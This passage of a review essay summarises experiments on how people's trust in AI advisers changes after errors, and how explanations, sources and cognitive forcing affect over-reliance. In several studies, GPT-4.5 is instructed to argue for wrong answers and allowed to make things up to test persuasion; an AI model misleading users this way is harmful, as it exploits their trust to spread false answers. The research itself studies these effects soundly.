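The number of errors may also explain why some studies find much quicker recovery than Dhuliawala and colleagues did. In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people assess 14 legal cases before and after getting an algorithm's advice. Trust fell after an occasional error, early or late, but quickly returned. Reliance fell significantly only after an early error, and it recovered too. The speed-dating experiments in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* found a similarly brief dip when following the AI had led to a bad outcome. In both papers, the AI soon gave useful advice again, and there was no run of confident errors like the one in the betting game.

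One error can have a longer effect, though. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions. The third answer was wrong. Trust fell immediately and recovered slowly, even though people soon rated individual answers as reliable again.

Part of that gap is to be expected, because a rating of one answer can recover as soon as the next answer looks right, while trust in the model should reflect its whole record. The learner's estimate would fall from 0.75 to 0.60 after the error, return to 0.75 after three right answers, and then rise more and more slowly to 0.91. Participants' trust followed a roughly similar curve, rising quickly at first and then levelling off. But some participants said they still distrusted the model at the end, which is hard to justify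 after one error in 20 trivia answers.

Martell and colleagues also tried three ways to restore trust: showing confidence scores, explaining what the system could do, and giving users more control and a chance to give feedback. Trust recovered equally well with all three. Since every participant got one of them, the comparison can't show whether any worked better than doing nothing.

In a survey outside the laboratory, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that their trust in chatbots was unchanged after experiences with made-up answers, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. The survey relied on participants' own accounts and didn't measure their trust before and after an error. Some of those who reported a significant loss hadn't known that chatbots make things up, and probably lost trust during the survey, when the researchers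 showed them an example. Others said that their trust depended on the question, and that they would never trust ChatGPT on something important that they knew nothing about.

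## Repeated errors and errors on easy tasks: experiments with generative AI

An error can only reduce people's trust if they know about it. In the betting game, participants learned the result after every answer, but chatbot users often never find out whether an answer was right. Jones and colleagues tested the effect of this feedback in four experiments, in which people discussed questions with an adviser, usually an AI, that had been right every time, half the time or never. People who learned the correct answers became less willing to follow a bad adviser, while those who didn't followed a bad adviser about as often as a good one.

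### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 questions with two options each, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One was about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, and asked when it would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting. The researchers wanted questions that people find hard, and participants got only 49% right, no better than guessing. Participants rated their confidence in each answer, from 0% for a pure guess to 100%.

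Each person then discussed five of the questions with the adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Its hidden instructions specified which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer, an "unhelpful" one always for the wrong answer, and a "mixed" one for the right answer twice. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the person's original answer.

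The 123 students in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table gives the share of disagreements in which they switched to the adviser's answer.

| Adviser | Round 1 | Round 4 | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Mixed | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Unhelpful | 56% | 35% | 61% |

The jump in the final round doesn't mean that people had forgiven the bad advisers, because they felt sure about the early questions (91% confidence on average) but unsure about the last one (21%). Jones and colleagues estimate that people this unsure would change their answer about 40% of the time by chance. The unhelpful adviser's 61% is therefore less dramatic than it looks, though still significantly above chance.

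It is also hard to justify. After four errors in four answers, the learner from the betting game who counts every answer equally would give the adviser a one-in-six chance of being right next time. With only two options, that learner should pick the answer the adviser argues against. Real people have also used other chatbots. Someone who had seen those chatbots get 18 out of 20 answers right, and simply added the four errors to that record, would still expect the adviser to be right 73% of the time. But a system that is right 90% of the time would make four errors in a row only once in 10,000 tries, so that person should have suspected that this adviser was different.

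Participants noticed the errors. They rated the unhelpful adviser 5.6 out of 7 for how often it had said incorrect things, and the helpful one 3.0. They were less sure why the adviser had been wrong, and rated honest mistakes (5.7) and instructions to mislead (5.9) about equally likely.

### The same advisers without feedback

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. In the final round they switched to the helpful adviser's answer 90% of the time, the mixed adviser's 88% and the unhelpful adviser's 89%. Reliance didn't change noticeably over the earlier rounds.

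Experiment 3 is a better test of feedback because the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get it or not. They also made the final question harder to get wrong, since each student had already answered it correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some students got a one-line hint naming an answer instead of a conversation.

| Format | Feedback | Switched to a wrong answer after a helpful record | Switched to a wrong answer after an unhelpful record |
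|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Every switch in this table is over-reliance. In conversations, feedback cut over-reliance on the bad adviser from 48% to 21%, but it seems to have raised over-reliance on the good adviser from 38% to 67%. People who had seen proof that the good adviser was right four times were easier to mislead the fifth time. Jones and colleagues don't emphasize this increase, but with roughly 50 people in each group, one that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

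This complicates the paper's conclusion that trust in language models starts high and "is lost rather than gained". In the first two experiments, people often followed the adviser from the start, so their reliance had little room to rise. When people had strong opinions of their own, a confirmed record of good advice seems to have made the adviser more persuasive.

The figures may slightly understate how persuasive an adviser that never gave in would be, because GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded that the person was right. It did so in about 8% of the conversations in Experiment 3, mostly in the final round.

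### Noticing errors without being told

People did not learn without feedback partly because of the design. In the first four rounds, the researchers used two questions that the person had confidently got right and two they had confidently got wrong. A helpful adviser agreed with the two right answers and disputed the two wrong ones, and an unhelpful adviser did the reverse. Either way, the adviser agreed with two answers the person felt sure of and disputed two others they felt equally sure of.

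Outside the experiment, whether an adviser agrees with people is often a useful clue to its accuracy. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people know nothing about a model's performance, their reliance on it is influenced by how often it agrees with them on questions they feel confident about. This works if their confident answers are usually right. But among Jones and colleagues' participants, 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong, because the questions were so misleading. With ordinary facts, people might well notice that an adviser is always wrong.

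Even in these experiments, people could sometimes tell true claims from false ones. In the opening round of the first two experiments, before the adviser had a track record, 84% of people switched their answer when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. Across all four experiments, people who were 90% confident in their original answer were an estimated 17 percentage points more likely to switch when the adviser argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood. Among those who were 50% confident, the difference was only about 1 point. People usually ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, which is when this ability protects them least.

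People didn't become warier of the adviser despite what they noticed about single answers. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. The unhelpful adviser had also agreed with two of their confident wrong answers, which may have offset the disagreements.

People who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, though those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder. The adviser persuaded people more often when it opened with flattery, but the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

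### Does an AI pay more for its mistakes than a person?

Experiment 4 bears on the claim behind algorithm aversion, that people judge a machine's errors more harshly than a human's. The adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and was right in either all four of the earlier rounds or two of them. All 263 people receiving advice got feedback. In the final round, they switched to the AI's answer 90% of the time if it had been right in all four rounds and 55% if it had been right in two. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

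The AI's record clearly mattered more than the human advisers' did, but this doesn't by itself show that people were harder on the AI's errors. Part of the gap arose because human advisers got little credit for being right. They were ordinary participants who often couldn't explain the answer they had to defend, and they made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they were arguing for the truth, compared with 5% for GPT-5.

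The opening rounds give a rough idea of how much errors reduced people's willingness to follow advice. People with a mixed AI adviser switched to its answer 74% of the time in the first round and 55% in the last. For mixed human advisers, the figures were 50% and 45%. The drop was larger for the AI, as algorithm aversion would predict, but it started from a much higher rate. After the AI had made two errors in four rounds, people still followed it about as often as they followed a human with a perfect record.

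### Why a mistake on an easy task might matter more

Jones and colleagues varied how often the AI was wrong, but which tasks it gets wrong may matter too. AI systems can fail at things people find easy, such as counting the letters in a word, and succeed at things people find hard. Researchers call this pattern the "jagged frontier".

In a person, failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability. Suppose a maths tutor is equally likely to be good or bad. Good tutors solve 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and bad tutors solve 80% and 30%. After one failure, the chance that the tutor is good is:

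after failing a hard problem: 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.70) = 36%

after failing an easy problem: 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) = 5%

The same reasoning misleads people about an AI if the problems that are hard for them aren't also hard for it. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school maths problems and found no relation between how hard a problem was for people and whether ChatGPT solved it. Participants nevertheless expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered their expectations for another problem more than seeing it fail a hard one. The effect was modest, with a difference of about 5 percentage points between a typical easy failure and a typical hard one, by the paper's regression estimate.

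Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with 905 current or expecting parents and Dewey, a real chatbot for parenting questions. Everyone saw conversations in which Dewey had given a useless answer, but some of the mistakes were more understandable than others. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is useless, but it is a more understandable mistake than recommending baby food.

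The stranger mistakes reduced trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the people who had seen them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% and 3.3% (roughly 6 and 15 people) went on to use Dewey, so there is little evidence about later use. The two groups saw the same questions in different wording, so the experiment tested the effect of how odd an error looks, which is not quite the same as the effect of how easy the task is.

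### Bidding for a diagram tool

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, directly compared errors on easy tasks with errors on hard ones, with money at stake. Each of 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool failed one, three or five times. In half of the groups it failed on the simplest diagrams, and in the other half on the most complex. People who saw five errors on easy tasks therefore saw the tool fail on the five simplest diagrams and succeed on the five most complex.

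Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price, wrote a prompt, and earned 50 cents if the tool drew the diagram correctly. Under these rules, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. Someone who expects the tool to succeed half the time, and doesn't mind risk, should bid 25 cents.

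| Errors in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the chance at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People bid less after seeing more errors, as expected, but the drop was small. Going from one error to five lowered the value of the chance by 20 cents but the average bid by only 6 cents. People who had seen one error also bid far less than the tool's record would justify, perhaps because they doubted they could write a good prompt, or because writing one takes effort.

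Errors on easy tasks did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard tasks (23 cents against 25, p = 0.16), and the gap was no wider when participants saw several errors. Anthis and colleagues also tested whether making errors on easy tasks was as bad as two more errors on hard ones. The results were mixed, and the test allowed a margin of 5 cents, nearly as large as the difference in bids between one error and five.

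This null result is compatible with Dreyfuss and Raux's maths experiment. A 5-point fall in the expected success rate would lower the value of a 50-cent prize by only 2.5 cents, and Anthis and colleagues can't rule out an effect that small. Their participants also saw a summary of the tool's error rate before bidding, so they had less need to guess its general ability from individual failures.

Averaging the bids may also have hidden an effect. Someone who had learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams should bid less on simple ones and more on complex ones. The new diagrams ranged from simple to complex, so these changes could cancel out.

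Anthis and colleagues similarly suggest that people mind unusual errors less when the errors follow a clear pattern, much as people don't distrust a calculator for being unable to hold a conversation. If so, errors that seem random should reduce trust more than errors on easy tasks, but the experiment didn't include random errors.

Errors on easy tasks had a slightly worse effect on people's answers to a questionnaire about how useful AI is to them (p = 0.036). In an exploratory analysis, they also lowered bids among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, but only in the groups that saw five errors. The evidence so far suggests that errors on easy tasks can hurt people's opinion of an AI a little more, but it shows no clear effect on how much people use the AI when they know its overall record.

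### What people say they do after a hallucination

Outside experiments, most of the evidence is self-reported. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, in December 2024 and January 2025. About two-thirds of those who used chatbots said they had come across made-up answers, and another 14% weren't sure.

Checking was the most common response. 38% said they always verify ChatGPT's answers, 51% said they verify some of them and 11% said they never do. A quarter said they decided whether to check based on what was at stake, for instance checking facts for a university essay but not general knowledge. Others restricted what they used it for. One now used it only as a supporting tool, and another had gone back to "normal 'googling'" for information. A third participant had become suspicious but used ChatGPT as much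 as before.

The 38% figure is doubtful. The paper cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy EY in which only 27% of users in Germany said they check AI content. Some participants who claimed to verify everything also admitted accepting ChatGPT's summaries uncritically. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people's accounts of when they check also didn't match the web pages they opened.

Few people described giving up chatbots altogether. Five participants had never used one, and some of them gave mistrust as the reason, but their mistrust can't have come from using chatbots. The survey would tend to miss people who had quit, since they have less reason to answer questions about ChatGPT.

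The survey is evidence that people who lose some trust in ChatGPT often keep using it and say they are more careful with it. It gives weaker support to the researchers' conclusion that people recalibrated their trust and did not lose it, because 31% reported a significant loss and nobody measured whether people's trust matched ChatGPT's accuracy.

### When trust falls sharply, a little or not at all

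In these experiments, reliance on the adviser fell most when people saw repeated errors, learned about each one immediately and had a good answer of their own. Among students who received feedback, had an unhelpful adviser and had confidently got the final question right, only 21% gave up their answer. When people lacked that confidence, most still followed the adviser even after feedback on four straight errors.

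One error among many successes usually has much less effect. In the betting game, bets fell measurably only after three confident errors. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found that people were similarly slow to adjust when 240 participants used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images. Their estimates of its accuracy moved in the right direction with experience, but only about half as far as the evidence justified.

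Participants also carried their estimates from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher someone rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of another. Biswas and colleagues say that a rational user would start afresh, but some carry-over seems sensible when the same system does both tasks. However, people who have seen a chatbot do well at grammar can then rate it higher than they otherwise would when it starts to plan trips badly.

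Some visible errors cause no detectable loss of trust in the AI, for example when people blame someone else. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged a technician who worked with AI support. When the technician made an error, people trusted the technician less, but their trust in the AI did not change significantly. The researchers didn't test whether the two effects differed.

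Who corrects the error can matter too. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) compared ways of correcting a social chatbot's factual mistake. The chatbot kept its credibility only when it corrected itself, because people took the admission as a sign of honesty. Even then, some people trusted it a little less than before the error.

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes people whose stated beliefs about an AI don't change after repeated corrective feedback. They may have stopped learning, but they may also have changed their minds too little to alter their rating, or grown tired of answering the same question.

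When feedback works, it can make people more selective about AI advice without making them reject all of it, as feedback combined with pay did in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment. Jones and colleagues point out that such feedback is rare in ordinary life. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, the consequences of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, and a failed job application could have many causes. Some questions, such as disputed points of history, never get a final answer.

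The feedback people do get is also uneven. When a chatbot's code doesn't run, the user finds out within seconds, but they may never notice a wrong date in a history answer. Users could therefore become wary of a chatbot on subjects where its errors are easy to see and keep trusting it on subjects where it is wrong more often.

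## Explanations and sources beside an answer: effects on right and wrong answers

People who aren't told whether an answer was right have to judge it by what comes with it, which with current chatbots is usually an explanation and often a few links to sources. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how both features affect people's use of right and wrong answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while links made them less likely to accept wrong ones, even though most people never clicked a link.

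### Sixteen people thinking aloud

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT over video calls in June 2024. Each person answered three questions, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado, and described their thoughts as they worked. Of ChatGPT's 48 first answers, 34 were right and 13 were wrong. People agreed with 33 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones.

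Participants then repeated the questions, using follow-up prompts to ChatGPT such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". In this small sample, they submitted the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases, while their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

Checking sources seemed to help more. Across both rounds, participants found the right answer in 11 cases where ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those they had checked sources. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until they looked at the sources.

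Contradictions also made people more wary. According to one reply, Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, yet each city had hosted them twice. People who noticed such contradictions often asked more questions.

### Eight versions of an answer

In the main experiment, 308 US adults answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. They got help from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Theta's answer came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links, or with both. Each person saw each format twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The researchers asked participants not to search the web and never told them which answers were right.

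The researchers took questions from children's trivia books and kept only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. One was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (the correct answer is no).

| Shown with the answer | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 78.2% |
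| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 31.8% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 76.9% |

In the top row, people accepted bare answers more often when the answers were wrong, because the chosen questions were ones where the wrong answer sounds more plausible.

Explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 5 points when the answer had no sources and 9 points when it did. The 5-point rise could be due to chance, but the average of the two rises probably isn't. Sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points when there was no explanation and 6 points when there was one.

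Kim and colleagues also conclude that sources increase reliance on right answers. The evidence for this is weaker, as the rise from 67.2% to 73.4% isn't among the effects they report as statistically significant. They did find that the effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers. This is arguably the more important result, because it means that sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

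When the AI was wrong, people who saw both an explanation and sources were about as accurate as people who saw only the answer (23.1% against 21.8%). But they were more confident, averaging 5.6 out of 7 against 4.9, and fewer of them wanted to ask a follow-up question (26% against 65%).

These differences may partly reflect the study's design. Because each person saw all eight versions, an answer without links or an explanation looked worse than the others. In written comments, 29 participants mentioned going against Theta when it gave no sources, and 28 when it gave no explanation. People who use a chatbot that never gives sources or explanations might not find its answers suspicious.

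### Why explanations persuade even when they are wrong

Participants rated how well each response justified its answer. Responses with an explanation and no links scored almost the same whether the answer was right (5.52 out of 7) or wrong (5.51).

This isn't surprising given how the researchers made them. They asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, and it wrote a fluent paragraph in support. An explanation is evidence for an answer only if it is harder to write a convincing one for a wrong answer. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and can always explain a right answer convincingly. If it can do the same for half of its wrong answers, the chance that a convincingly explained answer is right is:

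0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 89%

If it can do so for 95% of its wrong answers, the chance is:

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 81%

In the second case, the explanation tells the reader almost nothing, however good it sounds.

People may overrate a chatbot's explanations because they mistake them for a record of its reasoning. An explanation is an argument for the answer, and it may have little to do with how the model produced that answer. Nine of the 16 people in the think-aloud study nevertheless thought ChatGPT's explanations were at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. If that were true, bad reasoning would often show up in the explanation.

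Kim and colleagues also cite psychological research in which people found explanations compelling even when they had little content or included irrelevant details. Readers who don't know the subject tend to judge explanations by their fluency and detail, and language models produce fluent, detailed text whether or not they are right. Similarly, when participants in a study by Jones and colleagues got no feedback, more of them switched to a wrong answer after a conversation than after a one-line hint.

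Another reason is that many explanations don't make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, argue from five studies with 731 people that users weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so explanations can fail because they don't reduce that effort enough. A worked sum can reduce it enough, since a reader may find a mistake in the working with less effort than doing the sum from scratch. But if an AI says that skin contains more water than lungs because skin has many layers of cells, the explanation wouldn't help, since the reader would have to look it up as well as the answer.

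Lack of effort may not be the only cause, though, because plausible explanations also mislead AI systems that grade answers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 AI models rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when a plausible explanation came with them. Among the wrong answers that the models had labelled "definitely incorrect" when shown no explanation, they accepted 36–39% once a plausible one was added. They accepted only 10% when the added text gave no support for the answer, so the content of the argument seems to matter, not just the extra text.

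*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result for people who could not verify the answer. Showing them the model's reasoning, or an explanation written afterwards, made them more likely to accept its answer whether or not it was right. Only "dual" explanations, which argue both for and against the answer, made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, probably because a reader can compare two arguments without knowing the subject.

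### Contradictions as a warning sign

Three of Kim and colleagues' 12 wrong explanations happened to contradict the answer they were supposed to support. In one, the answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. In another, the answer was that skin contains more water than lungs, but the explanation gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. In the third, the answer was that all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, but the explanation included echidnas as another exception.

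People adopted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations (p = 0.002) and about 73% of those with no explanation. The contradictions mostly cancelled the extra persuasion an explanation usually brings, but made people little more careful than they were with no explanation.

The researchers also didn't add or remove the contradictions themselves, so the comparison is between different questions. People might have found the wrong answers to those three questions less plausible even without the contradictions.

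About 70% of people still adopted an answer when the paragraph below it contained the facts needed to refute it. Working out that 213 million is about half of 430 million takes a few seconds. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions, which would help people who skim.

### Who clicked on the sources

Each participant saw eight responses, four of which had links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, 45 clicked on at least one in all four responses, and the other 74 did so in only some. People clicked on at least one link in 26% of the responses that had them. In the think-aloud study, where a researcher was watching, the figure was 64%.

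People who clicked did better, particularly when the AI was wrong:

| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No links shown | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Links shown, none clicked | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| Links shown, at least one clicked | 81.7% | 37.0% |

People chose whether to click, so we can't attribute all of the difference to the links. They also spent longer on a question when they clicked, an average of 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1 minutes when they didn't.

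When people opened a source, they still adopted 63% of the wrong answers. The researchers checked that the pages were real and relevant, and found them mostly accurate. But they got the links by asking Perplexity why the wrong answer was correct, which may have turned up pages that seemed to support it. Participants may also have glanced at a long page without finding the relevant sentence.

*Show me the evidence* suggests that the benefit of sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment may have come more from the credibility of the linked sites than from their content. But credibility alone can't explain the results, because it should also have made wrong answers more persuasive. When the AI was wrong, people who saw links without clicking them did slightly better than people who saw no links, though that difference could be due to chance.

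Explanations may discourage people from checking. Participants clicked less often when a response included an explanation (about 24% versus 28%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Which display is best as the AI improves

Theta was right only half the time, and no designer would choose a display for an assistant that bad. The accuracy figures for the four displays can give a rough idea of what would happen with a better one. If the AI is right with probability p, the expected score with a given display is:

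score = p × (% correct when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (% correct when the AI is wrong)

| AI's accuracy | Nothing | Explanation only | Sources only | Explanation and sources | Adopting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.5 | 47.7 | 52.6 | 51.5 | 50 |
| 70% | 53.6 | 59.9 | 60.9 | 62.9 | 70 |
| 90% | 62.7 | 72.1 | 69.2 | 74.2 | 90 |

Showing sources without an explanation raises scores by 8.7 points when the AI is wrong and lowers them by 6.5 points when it is right, compared with showing both. The two displays give the same score when the AI is right 8.7 / (8.7 + 6.5) = 57% of the time. Sources alone are better below that rate, but above it adding an explanation helps because people accept more extra right answers than extra wrong ones. When the AI is right 90% of the time, the scores are about 69% with sources alone and 74% with both.

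The 57% break-even point is very imprecise. By a rough calculation, sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 25% to 90%. A safer conclusion is that sources are worth adding to an explanation at any level of accuracy, because in the experiment they improved scores whether the AI's answer was right or wrong.

The rates would probably change with the assistant's accuracy. At 90% accuracy, people do far worse with any of the four displays than if they copied every answer, because they reject at least a fifth of the right ones. They would probably learn to trust such an assistant and reject fewer of its answers with any display, so the choice of display would matter less for right answers. Sources might also become less useful for catching wrong answers, since people have little reason to keep clicking on links that nearly always confirm the answer.

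A better model's explanations would probably contain fewer contradictions, so the wrong ones would be more persuasive. Real links can also be worse than the ones in this experiment, because chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support the answer.

### Putting the evidence in the same window

Most people ignored Kim and colleagues' links, but people will look at evidence that is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites with help from a language model that was wrong about half of them. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict in the same window. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

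One group saw an explanation of the model's verdict, a second saw an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage for certainty. The first group used 39% of the model's wrong verdicts and 76% of its right ones, the second used 32% and 71%, and the third used 36% and 73%. The differences between groups were not statistically significant.

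The experiment is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that explanations needn't cause over-reliance when people have the evidence at hand, though the conclusion may be true. People who saw an explanation of the verdict followed about 3 percentage points more of the right verdicts and 4 points more of the wrong ones than people who didn't. Both differences are in the same direction as Kim and colleagues' results and not much smaller. With only about 70 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. Because everyone had access to the evidence, the experiment also can't show how much the evidence helped.

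The low rate of over-reliance may also have come from how the researchers framed the choice. Participants could either use the AI's prediction or "do more research", and those who chose research didn't have to do it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, rejecting the AI's answer meant committing to the opposite one.

Explanations did reduce how much of the evidence people opened. Without them, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them. This looks like a stronger version of the small drop in clicking in Kim and colleagues' experiment. It's a reason to worry about explanations even when they don't directly increase over-reliance. Reading a summary instead of two documents is sensible if the summary is accurate, but when the AI gets the verdict wrong, its summary may be wrong too.

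The researchers had removed the names of the sources. Even with the documents open, some participants judged them by appearances, taking statistics as a sign that a document was credible.

### Citations that show the working

Some claims have no web page to cite because the AI worked them out from data. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot for analysing visits to an online shop. When users point at a number in its reply, a panel shows the steps that produced it, including which visitors the chatbot counted.

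In the second experiment, 90 people rated the accuracy of ten claims from −3 to +3. Four of the claims were wrong. One of these was that a shop had over 2,000 times as many visits from the United States as from Colombia, when the true figure was 1,844.

| Shown with the claim | Average rating of right claims | Average rating of wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Computer code and its output | 2.4 | 0.0 |
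| Citation panel | 2.8 | −2.2 |

The software marked every wrong claim in red and highlighted the discrepancy in the citation panel, so participants only had to believe the warning. The panel's apparent success therefore shows that people heed accurate warnings, but it doesn't show that they can find errors by reading citations. A real system would also miss some errors and flag some correct claims.

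The code is a fairer test because nothing in it marked the errors. Showing it still lowered the average rating of wrong claims by 1.6 points and raised that of right claims by 1.3, although about half of the people who saw it had little or no programming experience. People could easily spot some errors by comparing the claim with the output. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument that explanations help when they make checking easy.

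Marking the errors also had the drawback of lowering the chatbot's overall reliability rating. People who saw the citation panel rated it 0.8, compared with 1.8 among those who saw code, although both groups had rated the same ten claims. Law and colleagues measured only ratings, so it is unclear whether people would have used the claims differently.

### Making people think first

If people skim explanations, another option is to make them think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt a quick decision. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to avoid hasty diagnoses.

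The 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions. In the forcing designs, people had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. Two ordinary designs, used for comparison, showed the suggestion and explanation immediately. The table gives the results for picking the right ingredient.

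| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Forcing made no significant difference to the overall score. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, people chose the correct ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. If people's accuracy with right and wrong AI answers stayed the same, forcing would lower overall scores once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time.

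Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the most effective designs least, but the evidence is mainly correlational. People who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. On average, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, but did not rate them significantly lower on trust or preference.

They also found that when a correct answer required both the right ingredient and the best replacement, forcing mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. For picking the ingredient alone, correct choices when the AI was wrong rose by 21 points among these people and 17 points among the rest, so the gap may be small.

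Newer results are mixed. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered law-school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o that was wrong about half the time. On the law-school questions, they got 36% right alone and 46% after the advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always followed the AI when only it was right and kept their own answers when only those were right. Answering first didn't solve the problem, but because everyone did so, the experiment can't show how much it helped.

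Bo and colleagues also tried giving people the AI's argument without its answer, to make them work harder for the advice. This helped people resist bad advice on both tasks, but they took longer, and on the bean task they were also less likely to move towards good advice. A plain reminder to verify the answer was the only change that significantly improved appropriate reliance, and only on the law-school questions. None of the changes significantly improved people's scores.

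In two studies with 264 and 210 people, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that showing only part of an explanation reduced over-reliance when people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three cognitive forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse.

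People can partly work out most of these tasks for themselves. Bo and colleagues left out factual questions that people either know or don't, because they wanted participants to be able to reason their way to an answer. Someone who has no idea whether lungs or skin contain more water can think for 30 seconds and still be no better able to judge the AI's answer. For questions like that, an interruption is more likely to help if it gets people to open a source.

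## Real and invented references in AI search

Opening a source helps only if the page exists and covers the claim. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed people AI search results with working links, one bad link, or no links. Links slightly increased people's trust in the results, and one bad link made no detectable difference. These findings seem to conflict with Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which links made people less likely to accept wrong answers.

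### Nine searches, six versions

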